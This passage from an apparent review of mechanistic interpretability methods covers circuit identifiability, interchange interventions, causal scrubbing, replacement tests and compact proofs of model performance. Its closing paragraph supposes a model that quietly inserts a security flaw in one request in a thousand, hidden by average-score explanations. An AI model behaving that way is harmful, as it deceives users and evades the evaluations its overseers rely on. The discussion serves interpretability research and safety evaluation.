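| A alone | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Three circuits have perfect scores. Running the network a million more times would not separate them, because A and B agree on every input.

Many researchers would choose the smallest circuit, but A alone and B alone are equally small. No other preference that treats A and B alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Preferring small circuits also leads to the wrong answer here, because it rules out the correct circuit, which contains both units.

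Setting the units directly decides between the circuits. Leaving B out of a circuit implies that changing B will not affect the output, so each circuit also predicts the results of interventions.

| Intervention | Full network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 1 when X is 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 when X is 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units is right each time. Ordinary ablation would also work. If a researcher sets A to 0 when X is 1, the network still outputs 1 through B, which contradicts the circuit with A alone. A neuroscientist who records two cells that always fire together may have no way to control one of them separately. A network researcher can do it by changing one number and running the network again.

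*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also shows that if some allowed explanation is exactly right, asking more questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit all the answers. But it is hard to know which questions to ask. The choice is obvious with two units, but in a language model a second pathway may take over only in certain contexts, as in self-repair, and nobody can test every combination of parts and prompts.

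### Swapping a variable

Researchers who already have an algorithm in mind can test it with causal abstraction. They match each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching activations. The usual change is an interchange intervention, which gives the variable the value it had on another input.

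One standard task gives a network four items and asks whether the first pair and the second pair both match or both differ. The answer is yes for "A A B B" and "A B C D", and no for "A A B C". A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, checks whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results. This swap replaces the left-pair result on one input with the left-pair result from another.

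| Run of the algorithm | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input: A B C C | Different | Same | No |
| Second input: D D E F | Same | Different | No |
| First input, with the left-pair result from the second | Same | Same | Yes |

The researcher then runs the network on "A B C C" and copies in the activations that supposedly hold the left-pair result from its run on "D D E F". If the network now answers yes, the swap counts as a success. The network cannot produce a yes by repeating its answer to either input, because both answers were no. A yes is also evidence against one rival explanation, that these activations store the first item. Under that explanation, the swap would in effect change the input to "D B C C", and the network would still answer no.

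The interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of successful swaps:

IIA = swaps on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's / all swaps tried

If 90 of 100 randomly chosen swaps succeed, IIA is 0.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.84 to 0.96. Researchers typically publish only the accuracy, without the interval. Guessing would give about 0.5 on a yes-or-no task with balanced answers.

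This test is stricter than faithfulness, and it settles the two-pathway case because setting A to 1 when X is 0 is the same as copying A's value from a run where X is 1. But IIA scores one proposed algorithm at a time, so two incompatible algorithms could both score perfectly.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens in networks small enough that the candidate explanations can be listed. The main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Several combinations of simpler steps produce XOR, such as "either input, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

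To find circuits, they deleted everything outside each candidate and kept the 85 candidates that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate. A made-up example shows why a unit can have several such readings.

| Inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reading it as "on" from 1 upwards | Off | On | On | On |
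| Reading it as "on" only at 2 | Off | Off | Off | On |

The first reading makes the unit an OR gate, and the second makes it an AND gate. The behavior of later units rules out some combinations of readings, but an average of about 536 combinations per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network where each had perfect IIA. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements. So interchange interventions, which had settled the two-pathway case, did not show which algorithm the network was using.

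As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one idle connection count separately, although few people would call them rival theories. The search can also create rivals, because the invented unit actually adds its inputs and a search limited to logic gates cannot give that answer. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so there is little evidence to separate the explanations. Even so, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that many incompatible circuits remain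 after selecting for both faithfulness and small size. In the tests on networks of different widths, the researchers also skipped circuits that included more than about 70 per cent of the network, so those counts are too low.

It is unclear what this implies for language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations for each function fell as they added functions, up to about four, perhaps because a network that computes more has less room for redundancy. A language model performs far more tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but it also has far more parts. As a step towards larger models, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers, but they had made those layers only three units wide, so the part they searched was no bigger than the toy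 networks. They reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why, but their evidence does not show that it persists.

### Maps that can fit almost anything

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which represent the variable. The researcher swaps those numbers and converts the list back into activations. Distributed alignment search normally learns a linear map, a rotation of the axes. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map, and activations may encode some variables nonlinearly.

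Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof relies on five assumptions and covers swaps of values that come from real inputs, the kind of swap researchers normally use.

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| It is possible to list all the inputs one by one | True of text |
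| Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer | Roughly true in practice |
| Every layer has some state that leads to each possible answer | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
| The algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers | Likely if the network is large enough |
| The network gives the right answers | True of the networks people usually study |

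If every input produces distinct activations in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can use them to identify the input and look up what the algorithm's variable should be. After a swap, the map can produce whatever activations make the remaining layers give the algorithm's answer. The map works like a lookup table, so how the network itself solves the task hardly matters. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

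The theorem does not cover networks with random weights, because they do not solve the task, but in experiments flexible maps fitted them too. On the task with two pairs, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 per cent in a small random network. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm for the indirect-object task that has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, this algorithm perfectly fitted all the untrained Pythia models they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet its IIA was close to perfect throughout training.

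None of the flexible maps made the algorithm that stores the first item score much above 50 per cent, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was still too simple. More importantly, a map trained for the indirect-object task on one set of names had low IIA when tested on another. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find their order. These results make it harder to trust the gains from non-linear methods in the competition built on MIB, at least until someone repeats the tests on inputs that differ more from the training data.

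### What to do about the rivals

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map came close to a perfect score only late in training, and its score roughly followed the model's own performance on the task, as a good measure should. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on this ground. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task. And if a network encodes a variable in a non-linear way, a linear map will miss it. Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be and never fully resolved it. Fitting the same kind of map to random networks at least shows how much of the score comes from the map.

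Testing on new material is more convincing, as long as a map that had only memorised the training cases would fail on it. More swaps with the same names would not have exposed the memorising map. Researchers can hold back whole sets of names, sentence templates or kinds of intervention, and check whether a map trained without them still predicts what the network does. This rules out explanations that fit only the training cases, but it cannot distinguish between two that both generalise, as A alone and B alone do if nobody intervenes on the units.

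Some people would accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and yield identical predictions. When explanations tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the two-pathway network before any intervention, we would report that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour. That is more useful than naming one at random, because someone who knew only about A would delete it to remove the behaviour and find that nothing had changed.

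Realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should look for evidence rich enough to reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates this view with work by Atticus Geiger and co-workers, which uses causal abstraction to define what it means to implement an algorithm. The paper responds that realists need identifiability more than anyone, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while a rival fits equally well. The two-pathway example is encouraging for realists because better evidence singled out the right circuit. The XOR network is harder for them. Its weights fully specify the arithmetic it performs, but more interventions may not settle which simplified description of that arithmetic should count as its algorithm.

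The right response depends partly on why several explanations pass. If the network really contains several sufficient pathways, researchers need more targeted interventions. If the allowed explanations are so flexible that many of them fit, as with unrestricted maps, researchers need to allow fewer explanations.

### Claims that should hold elsewhere

When several explanations predict the same behaviour, treating them as interchangeable is safe only for the inputs already tested. Suppose B copies X in English text but stays at 0 in French. The circuits with A alone and B alone are equally faithful on English prompts, but on French prompts A alone still reproduces the network, while B alone fails whenever X is 1. A researcher who tested only English prompts could therefore choose B and get a perfect result that doesn't generalise.

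Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state each claim as a causal quantity, along with the interventions that support it and the rival explanations those interventions don't rule out. They sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, illustrated here with a model's refusals.

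| Rung | Claim about refusal |
|---|---|
| Association | These activations predict whether the model refuses |
| Intervention | Changing them changes how often it refuses on a set of prompts |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where it complied, changing them would have made it refuse |

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues consider the third rung, counterfactuals, largely out of reach without further assumptions. That seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without an intervention. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. For example, to find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised it as harmful, the researcher first has to know which change in the activations amounts to recognising harm.

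Identifying such a concept depends on how the data vary. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for speech and another for music, with values s and m. A second autoencoder could store s + m and s − m instead and reconstruct the activations equally well, since half the sum of its two features gives s and half their difference gives m. If recordings usually contain either speech or music, the first autoencoder usually has fewer active features, so a preference for few active features favours it. If speech and music always occur together at equal strength, s − m is always 0, so the second autoencoder has fewer active features and the same preference favours it instead. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of autoencoder that provably recovers the concepts that vary between pairs of texts, apart from their order and scale, but it cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together.

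How much a researcher has to identify also depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary still separates the two classes. Steering a model towards a concept requires finding the group of directions that carries it, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating individual elements. A method can therefore be good enough for steering but not for editing.

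Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how well researchers match their claims to their evidence. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. This count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely by convention, so it is better evidence about the field's wording than about how many findings are wrong.

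### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, would make this a condition of publication. Authors would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions, with the evidence for each, in a numbered section. For each core assumption, they would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a description of a finding that would count against it. They would also discuss how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

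The audit behind the proposal is weaker than the proposal. It found no section on such assumptions in its larger sample of 30 papers, but it covered only their titles and abstracts. Two coders also found that between 19 and 26 of the papers offered a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without separately stating their assumptions. The count depends on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements, and agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.43). By the stricter count, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about patching illusions have made researchers in that area more careful.

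The smaller audit of ten papers has a different problem. It records no test in Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object circuit that could have counted against the claim, but the study's completeness test, described earlier, did count against it. Wang and colleagues had no section headed "identification assumptions", but they tested the most important assumption about a circuit, that it leaves nothing out.

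Lin and Liu's best argument is that some unstated assumptions later turned out to be false. Studies of sparse autoencoders often assumed that the autoencoders' features were the model's basic units. Patrick Leask and colleagues then found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, and that features from the larger one could be broken down further. If the earlier studies had stated the assumption, readers would have known which conclusions to revisit.

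Critics worry that authors would fill such a section with standard phrases. Lin and Liu recognise the risk and want reviewers to distinguish real tests from a completed checklist. Even a short entry can be useful if it is specific. Someone who reported A alone as the circuit in the two-pathway network would have to write, "We assume that no other unit can carry X to the output." A reviewer could check that in one run by setting A to 0 when X is 1.

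## Standards that only full access makes possible

One run can test one assumption, but an explanation of a whole behaviour rests on many. Researchers who say that a circuit has five parts imply that nothing else in the network matters, that each part responds only to the things they list, and that the five parts together produce the answer. Neuroscientists cannot test all such claims at once in a brain, or prove a result that covers every possible input, but researchers with full access to a network can do the first and, if the network is very small, the second.

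### Making every swap the explanation allows

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, turns an explanation into a list of activations that should be interchangeable. For example, if a unit records only whether a review contains "good", its activation on one review with "good" should work as well as its activation on any other review with "good".

To use causal scrubbing, the researcher supplies a set of inputs, a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of what they think the network computes, and a list of which parts correspond. The algorithm picks an input and works backwards from the output. When it reaches a part that the explanation includes, it replaces that part's activation with the activation from a random input on which the explanation gives the part the same value. For a part that the explanation leaves out, it uses any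 random input. The algorithm makes all these swaps in the same run, and the explanation predicts that the network will perform as well as before, whereas an interchange intervention usually changes one variable and tests whether the network gives the new answer that the explanation predicts.

share of performance kept = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

Here L is the loss, a measure of the network's error, and L_random is the loss after shuffling the right answers.

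In the toy network that scores film reviews, unit B is 1 only when a review contains both "good" and "not", and it then lowers the score by 2. Suppose the network's own scores are the right answers, the four kinds of review are equally common, and someone claims that B detects "not". Under this claim, they could swap B's activation between any two reviews that both contain "not" or both lack it.

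| Review contains | Right score | B after the swap | Score after the swap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Neither word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" and "good" | −2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or −2 | 2 |
| "not" | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or −2 | 2 |

Scrubbing raises the average loss from 0 to 1, while shuffling the answers raises it to 4, so the network keeps 75 per cent of its performance under scrubbing. The correct description of B allows fewer swaps, and the network keeps 100 per cent. But if every review contained "good", the network would also keep 100 per cent under the wrong claim. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

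The first real test was on a small transformer that decides whether the brackets in a sequence balance. According to the explanation, two attention heads check that the sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and starts with an opening one, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. When the explanation included details of how the first two heads get their information, the swaps preserved 88 per cent of the model's performance. With details of the third head instead, they preserved 84 per cent, and with both sets of details they preserved 72 per cent.

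The second test was on how induction heads in a two-layer model continue repeated text. The simple account kept only 35 per cent of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86 per cent by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding paths that the simple account had left out. The simple account omitted much of what the heads were doing, though it was not exactly wrong.

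A score of 100 per cent for performance kept after scrubbing can still hide mistakes. A network that is right on 80 of 100 prompts both before and after scrubbing gets this score, even if 20 prompts went from wrong to right and 20 others from right to wrong. Comparing the results prompt by prompt would reveal these changes.

Scrubbing can also make a network look better than it is. Suppose two parts each add an error of +1 or −1 and always err in the same direction. Their combined error is then +2 or −2, and its square is always 4. If the explanation ignores this correlation, scrubbing may draw the two errors from different inputs. The errors then cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. Redwood Research hopes to catch such mistakes by letting an adversary add details to the explanation that change the score as much as possible.

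Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the researchers admitted being unsure whether a score such as 50 per cent meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. In the film-review example, a wrong description of one of only two units still scored 75 per cent.

The method can also be slow, because the algorithm visits a part once for every path from that part to the output. In a diagram with ten layers of three parts, each connected to every part in the next layer, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, paths from one end to the other.

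### Replacing a part and reporting what is left over

Causal scrubbing tests which inputs a part treats alike, but the researcher doesn't have to say what activation the part will produce. A replacement test requires this. The researcher writes a simpler rule for the part and splits its activation in two:

activation = prediction + leftover

Researchers then run the network with the prediction alone and report how much worse it performs. Redwood Research did something similar with one attention head in the bracket model. It predicted the head's output from the share of brackets that were opening brackets, and took the part of the output that the prediction missed from a random input.

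Researchers can also train the substitute. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one shared set of features. The model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories. The study measured

fidelity = 1 − (L_replaced − L_original) / (L_ablated − L_original)

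where L_ablated is the loss after zero ablation of the same layer. Fidelity was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last, so an average over all the layers would have hidden where the description failed.

Fidelity depends on the ablation baseline. If replacing a layer raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.5, fidelity is 0.75 when ablation raises the loss to 4, but 0.94 when ablation raises it to 10. Zero ablation can do artificial damage, as it did with unit U, and the more damage it does, the higher the replacement's fidelity.

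Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues handled the leftover differently when they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's layers of ordinary units with a trained substitute, then added the leftovers back as separate error terms. The rewritten model therefore gave exactly the original output on the prompt they were studying. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. It is more informative to measure how much of the answer depends on those terms.

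### Checking each step and the whole chain

Each step of an explanation can be right on most inputs while the whole explanation is often wrong. If ten steps are each wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, the explanation could be wrong on as many as half. With twenty such steps, it could be wrong on every input.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires both kinds of check. The researcher writes the explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network, and supplies two translators, one from activations to the program's symbols and one from symbols back to activations. The explanation must then satisfy four axioms.

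| Axiom | Question |
|---|---|
| Component equivalence | Given the network's state before a step, does the program predict its state afterwards? |
| Prefix equivalence | Given only the input, does the program predict the network's state after each step? |
| Component replaceability | Does the network give the same answer if the program takes over one step? |
| Prefix replaceability | Does it give the same answer if the program takes over everything up to that step? |

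The result is an error rate for each condition, with a confidence limit. The first two conditions are the main difference from causal scrubbing, which compares only the network's outputs, not its intermediate values.

Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that solves a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. The model takes a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)" and outputs whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right 99.76 per cent of the time. In their explanation, the first half of the model reads the clauses, and 34 units in the second half test the 32 possible choices. The model outputs yes if any of these units is active.

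The account of the first half matched the network on all 80,000 test formulas, as long as the order of the two terms in a clause didn't matter. The 34 units were harder to describe. In the simpler of two versions, each unit responds to any one of several choices that satisfy the formula. The other version uses decision trees, in which a choice can also make a unit less active. The figures are upper confidence limits.

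| Description of the 34 units | Formulas where it gets any unit wrong | Formulas where replacement changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

Someone who tested only the final answer would choose the simple description, although it is much worse at predicting what the units do.

Researchers have a lot of freedom in designing the translators. When Palumbo and colleagues turned symbols back into activations, they set each active unit to 2, well above their 0.5 threshold for counting a unit as active. Without this boost, replacing the units with decision trees changed up to 24.9 per cent of answers instead of 1.28 per cent.

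Palumbo and colleagues also tested a 2023 explanation of a model that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The model's internal values are continuous, so they had to group them before checking for a match. One grouping produced no mismatches, while rounding to one decimal place produced mismatches on nearly every input. The successful grouping treated two states as equal if they had the same later effects, so using it comes close to testing only the model's answer again. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Fitting the same translators to null models would help show how much of the agreement comes from the translators.

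### Changing the network to order

Under Gurushankar and Grover's definition of reverse engineering, described earlier, the test is instead to find the smallest set of changes that would give a system a desired behaviour.

One example is a communication network that sends two bits to each of two receivers, although each line can carry only one bit. Each receiver gets one of the bits directly. A shared middle line carries 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match, so each receiver can work out the other bit. Someone who understands this can change just one receiver's output by altering the top or bottom line, or both outputs by altering the middle line.

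Their proof that no procedure works for every system uses Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation. A procedure that always found the smallest set of changes needed to produce a behaviour would return "no changes" exactly when the system already behaved that way. It could therefore be used to check any program for that behaviour, and Rice's theorem shows that no program can do this for every other program. But the proof assumes that a system's parts can store infinitely many different values, whereas a computer stores a neural network's activations with limited precision. A procedure for neural networks may therefore exist, though it could take impossibly long to run.

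Gurushankar and Grover see no natural reason to look for minimal changes in artificial networks. Each extra site in a brain may mean more surgery, but editing a million weights takes little more effort than editing one. Requiring minimal changes is still useful as a test of understanding, because otherwise anyone could produce the desired behaviour by retraining the whole network, without learning how it had worked before.

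### Proving how well a network performs

Causal scrubbing and the four axioms use a sample of inputs, so their results have sampling error, whereas a proof covers every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 models, each from a different seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had a single attention head and no layers of ordinary units, and accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent. They examined one model closely and found that its head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Measurements on all 151 models were consistent with this account.

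There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model. An explanation of how the model works allows a shorter proof. The head's output is a weighted average, so, roughly speaking, a mixture of two wrong numbers cannot distort the model's output more than the worse of them would alone. A precise version of this argument reduces the check to sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

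A proof can be even shorter if it assumes the worst about anything it doesn't calculate exactly. Suppose one part of a model always puts the right answer ahead by at least 3, and another part can reduce that lead by at most 2. This proves that the right answer stays ahead on every input, without checking the two parts together. If the second part could reduce the lead by 4, the proof couldn't rule out errors, even if the two worst cases never occur on the same input.

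| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts of the model | 2 million | 61.0% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each model, and shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. The strength of the guarantee also depended on how faithful the explanation was to the model. Certain proofs treated the attention pattern as depending only on the size of each number, and they gave stronger guarantees for models in which this was closer to the truth. Where this relationship was clearest, it accounted for 41 per cent of the variation between models.

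A wrong explanation can lower the accuracy that such a proof guarantees, but it cannot make the proof invalid. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation. A short proof that guarantees high accuracy is strong evidence for the explanation, but a low guarantee may be due to a weak proof method. In one case, a better method of bounding sums raised the proven accuracy from 35 to 70 per cent with a proof of about the same length.

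The main obstacle is that small errors add up. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained terms, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to no more than about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst-case error for their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, but the result would then be an estimate rather than a proof.

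### Beyond the largest of four numbers

Later work applied compact proofs to networks trained on other tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival explanations of networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering four objects. A new explanation gave stronger guarantees with more compact proofs than earlier ones. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the true accuracy. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof for a layer of ordinary units in networks that do modular addition. Earlier explanations had described this layer's output but not how the layer computed it.

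Researchers had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how, in principle, they could build one from any crosscoder. The proof follows the difference between the real activations and the crosscoder's version of them from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can multiply the difference between two sets of activations. If K were 2 and every layer added an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error would be 0.1 after one layer, 0.7 after three and about 102 after ten. The limit was too loose to guarantee anything about TinyStories-Instruct-33M as a whole, and was informative only within a single layer of ordinary units.

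Some of the new error arises because several features affect the same unit. Penalising this during training raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a unit from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. A stronger penalty raised the share to about 80 per cent but halved fidelity in one layer. Making a description easier to use in a proof can therefore make it less faithful to the model.

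### What "exhaustive" can cover

The guarantee could cover all 16.8 million inputs because the task is tiny. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of length four because running every sequence of a greater length was not feasible. Running every ten-token prompt through a language model is impossible in practice.

Testing every combination of parts becomes impossible just as quickly. The table shows how long it would take to ablate sets of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads at one set per second.

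| Sets of heads | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 2.4 minutes |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 2.9 hours |
| Triples | 487,344 | 5.6 days |
| All subsets | 2.2 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10³⁵ years |

A model with 144 heads has 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets of heads, because each head can be either in or out of a subset. Testing all of them at a billion subsets per second would take 7 × 10²⁶ years.

Researchers would not need to try every subset if they had a reliable shortcut. But in 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many circuit-finding problems in networks of ordinary units are intractable under the standard assumptions of computer science. These include finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour. Many of the problems remain intractable even when the researcher accepts an approximate answer.

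Researchers can achieve some more modest goals, such as finding a circuit that works but would fail without one particular unit. The full network works and an empty one does not, so removing units one at a time in a fixed order must break the behaviour at some point. A binary search can find such a point among GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons in about 16 tests. The resulting circuit could still contain thousands of unnecessary neurons.

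These results concern the worst case, and circuits in trained networks may be easier to find than the theory suggests. Finding the shortest delivery route is also intractable in general, yet companies plan good routes every day. But finding a small circuit with a quick search does not prove that no smaller one exists, or that no other circuit would work as well.

### Are these standards only for toy models?

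Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, concluded that faithful explanations of realistic models are out of reach. In a later comment on Redwood Research's post, he said he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. His team abandoned interpretability a few months after getting its results. He would now judge methods that use a model's internals by their performance on practical tasks. He also suspected that few people had adopted causal scrubbing because it was annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had worked fairly well on several tiny models, and that the explanation of modular addition had held up.

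The record so far supports Shlegeris on complete explanations.

| Test | Largest network in the work described here |
|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task, with results that Shlegeris calls mediocre |
| Replacement with the leftover reported | Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time |
| The four axioms | A two-layer transformer for 2-SAT |
| Smallest set of changes | Simple communication and computing networks |
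| Proof for a whole network | Small networks trained on one mathematical task |
| Proof for a single layer | TinyStories-Instruct-33M |

Partial results can still be useful. The score of 35 per cent for induction heads showed that the explanation was incomplete, and the later rise to 86 per cent showed that the added paths mattered. Researchers can use such a score to compare two explanations of the same network without deciding what counts as a pass. A proof about one layer is also useful to anyone who wants to simplify or monitor that layer.

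A partial explanation is less reassuring for safety, because an average score gives little weight to rare behaviour. Suppose a model writes sound code on 999 requests in 1,000 and inserts a security flaw on the other. An explanation that covers only the sound code could still reproduce 99.9 per cent of the model's performance. Researchers would have to score the explanation separately on requests that trigger the flaw to expose the omission, and they may not know which requests those are.
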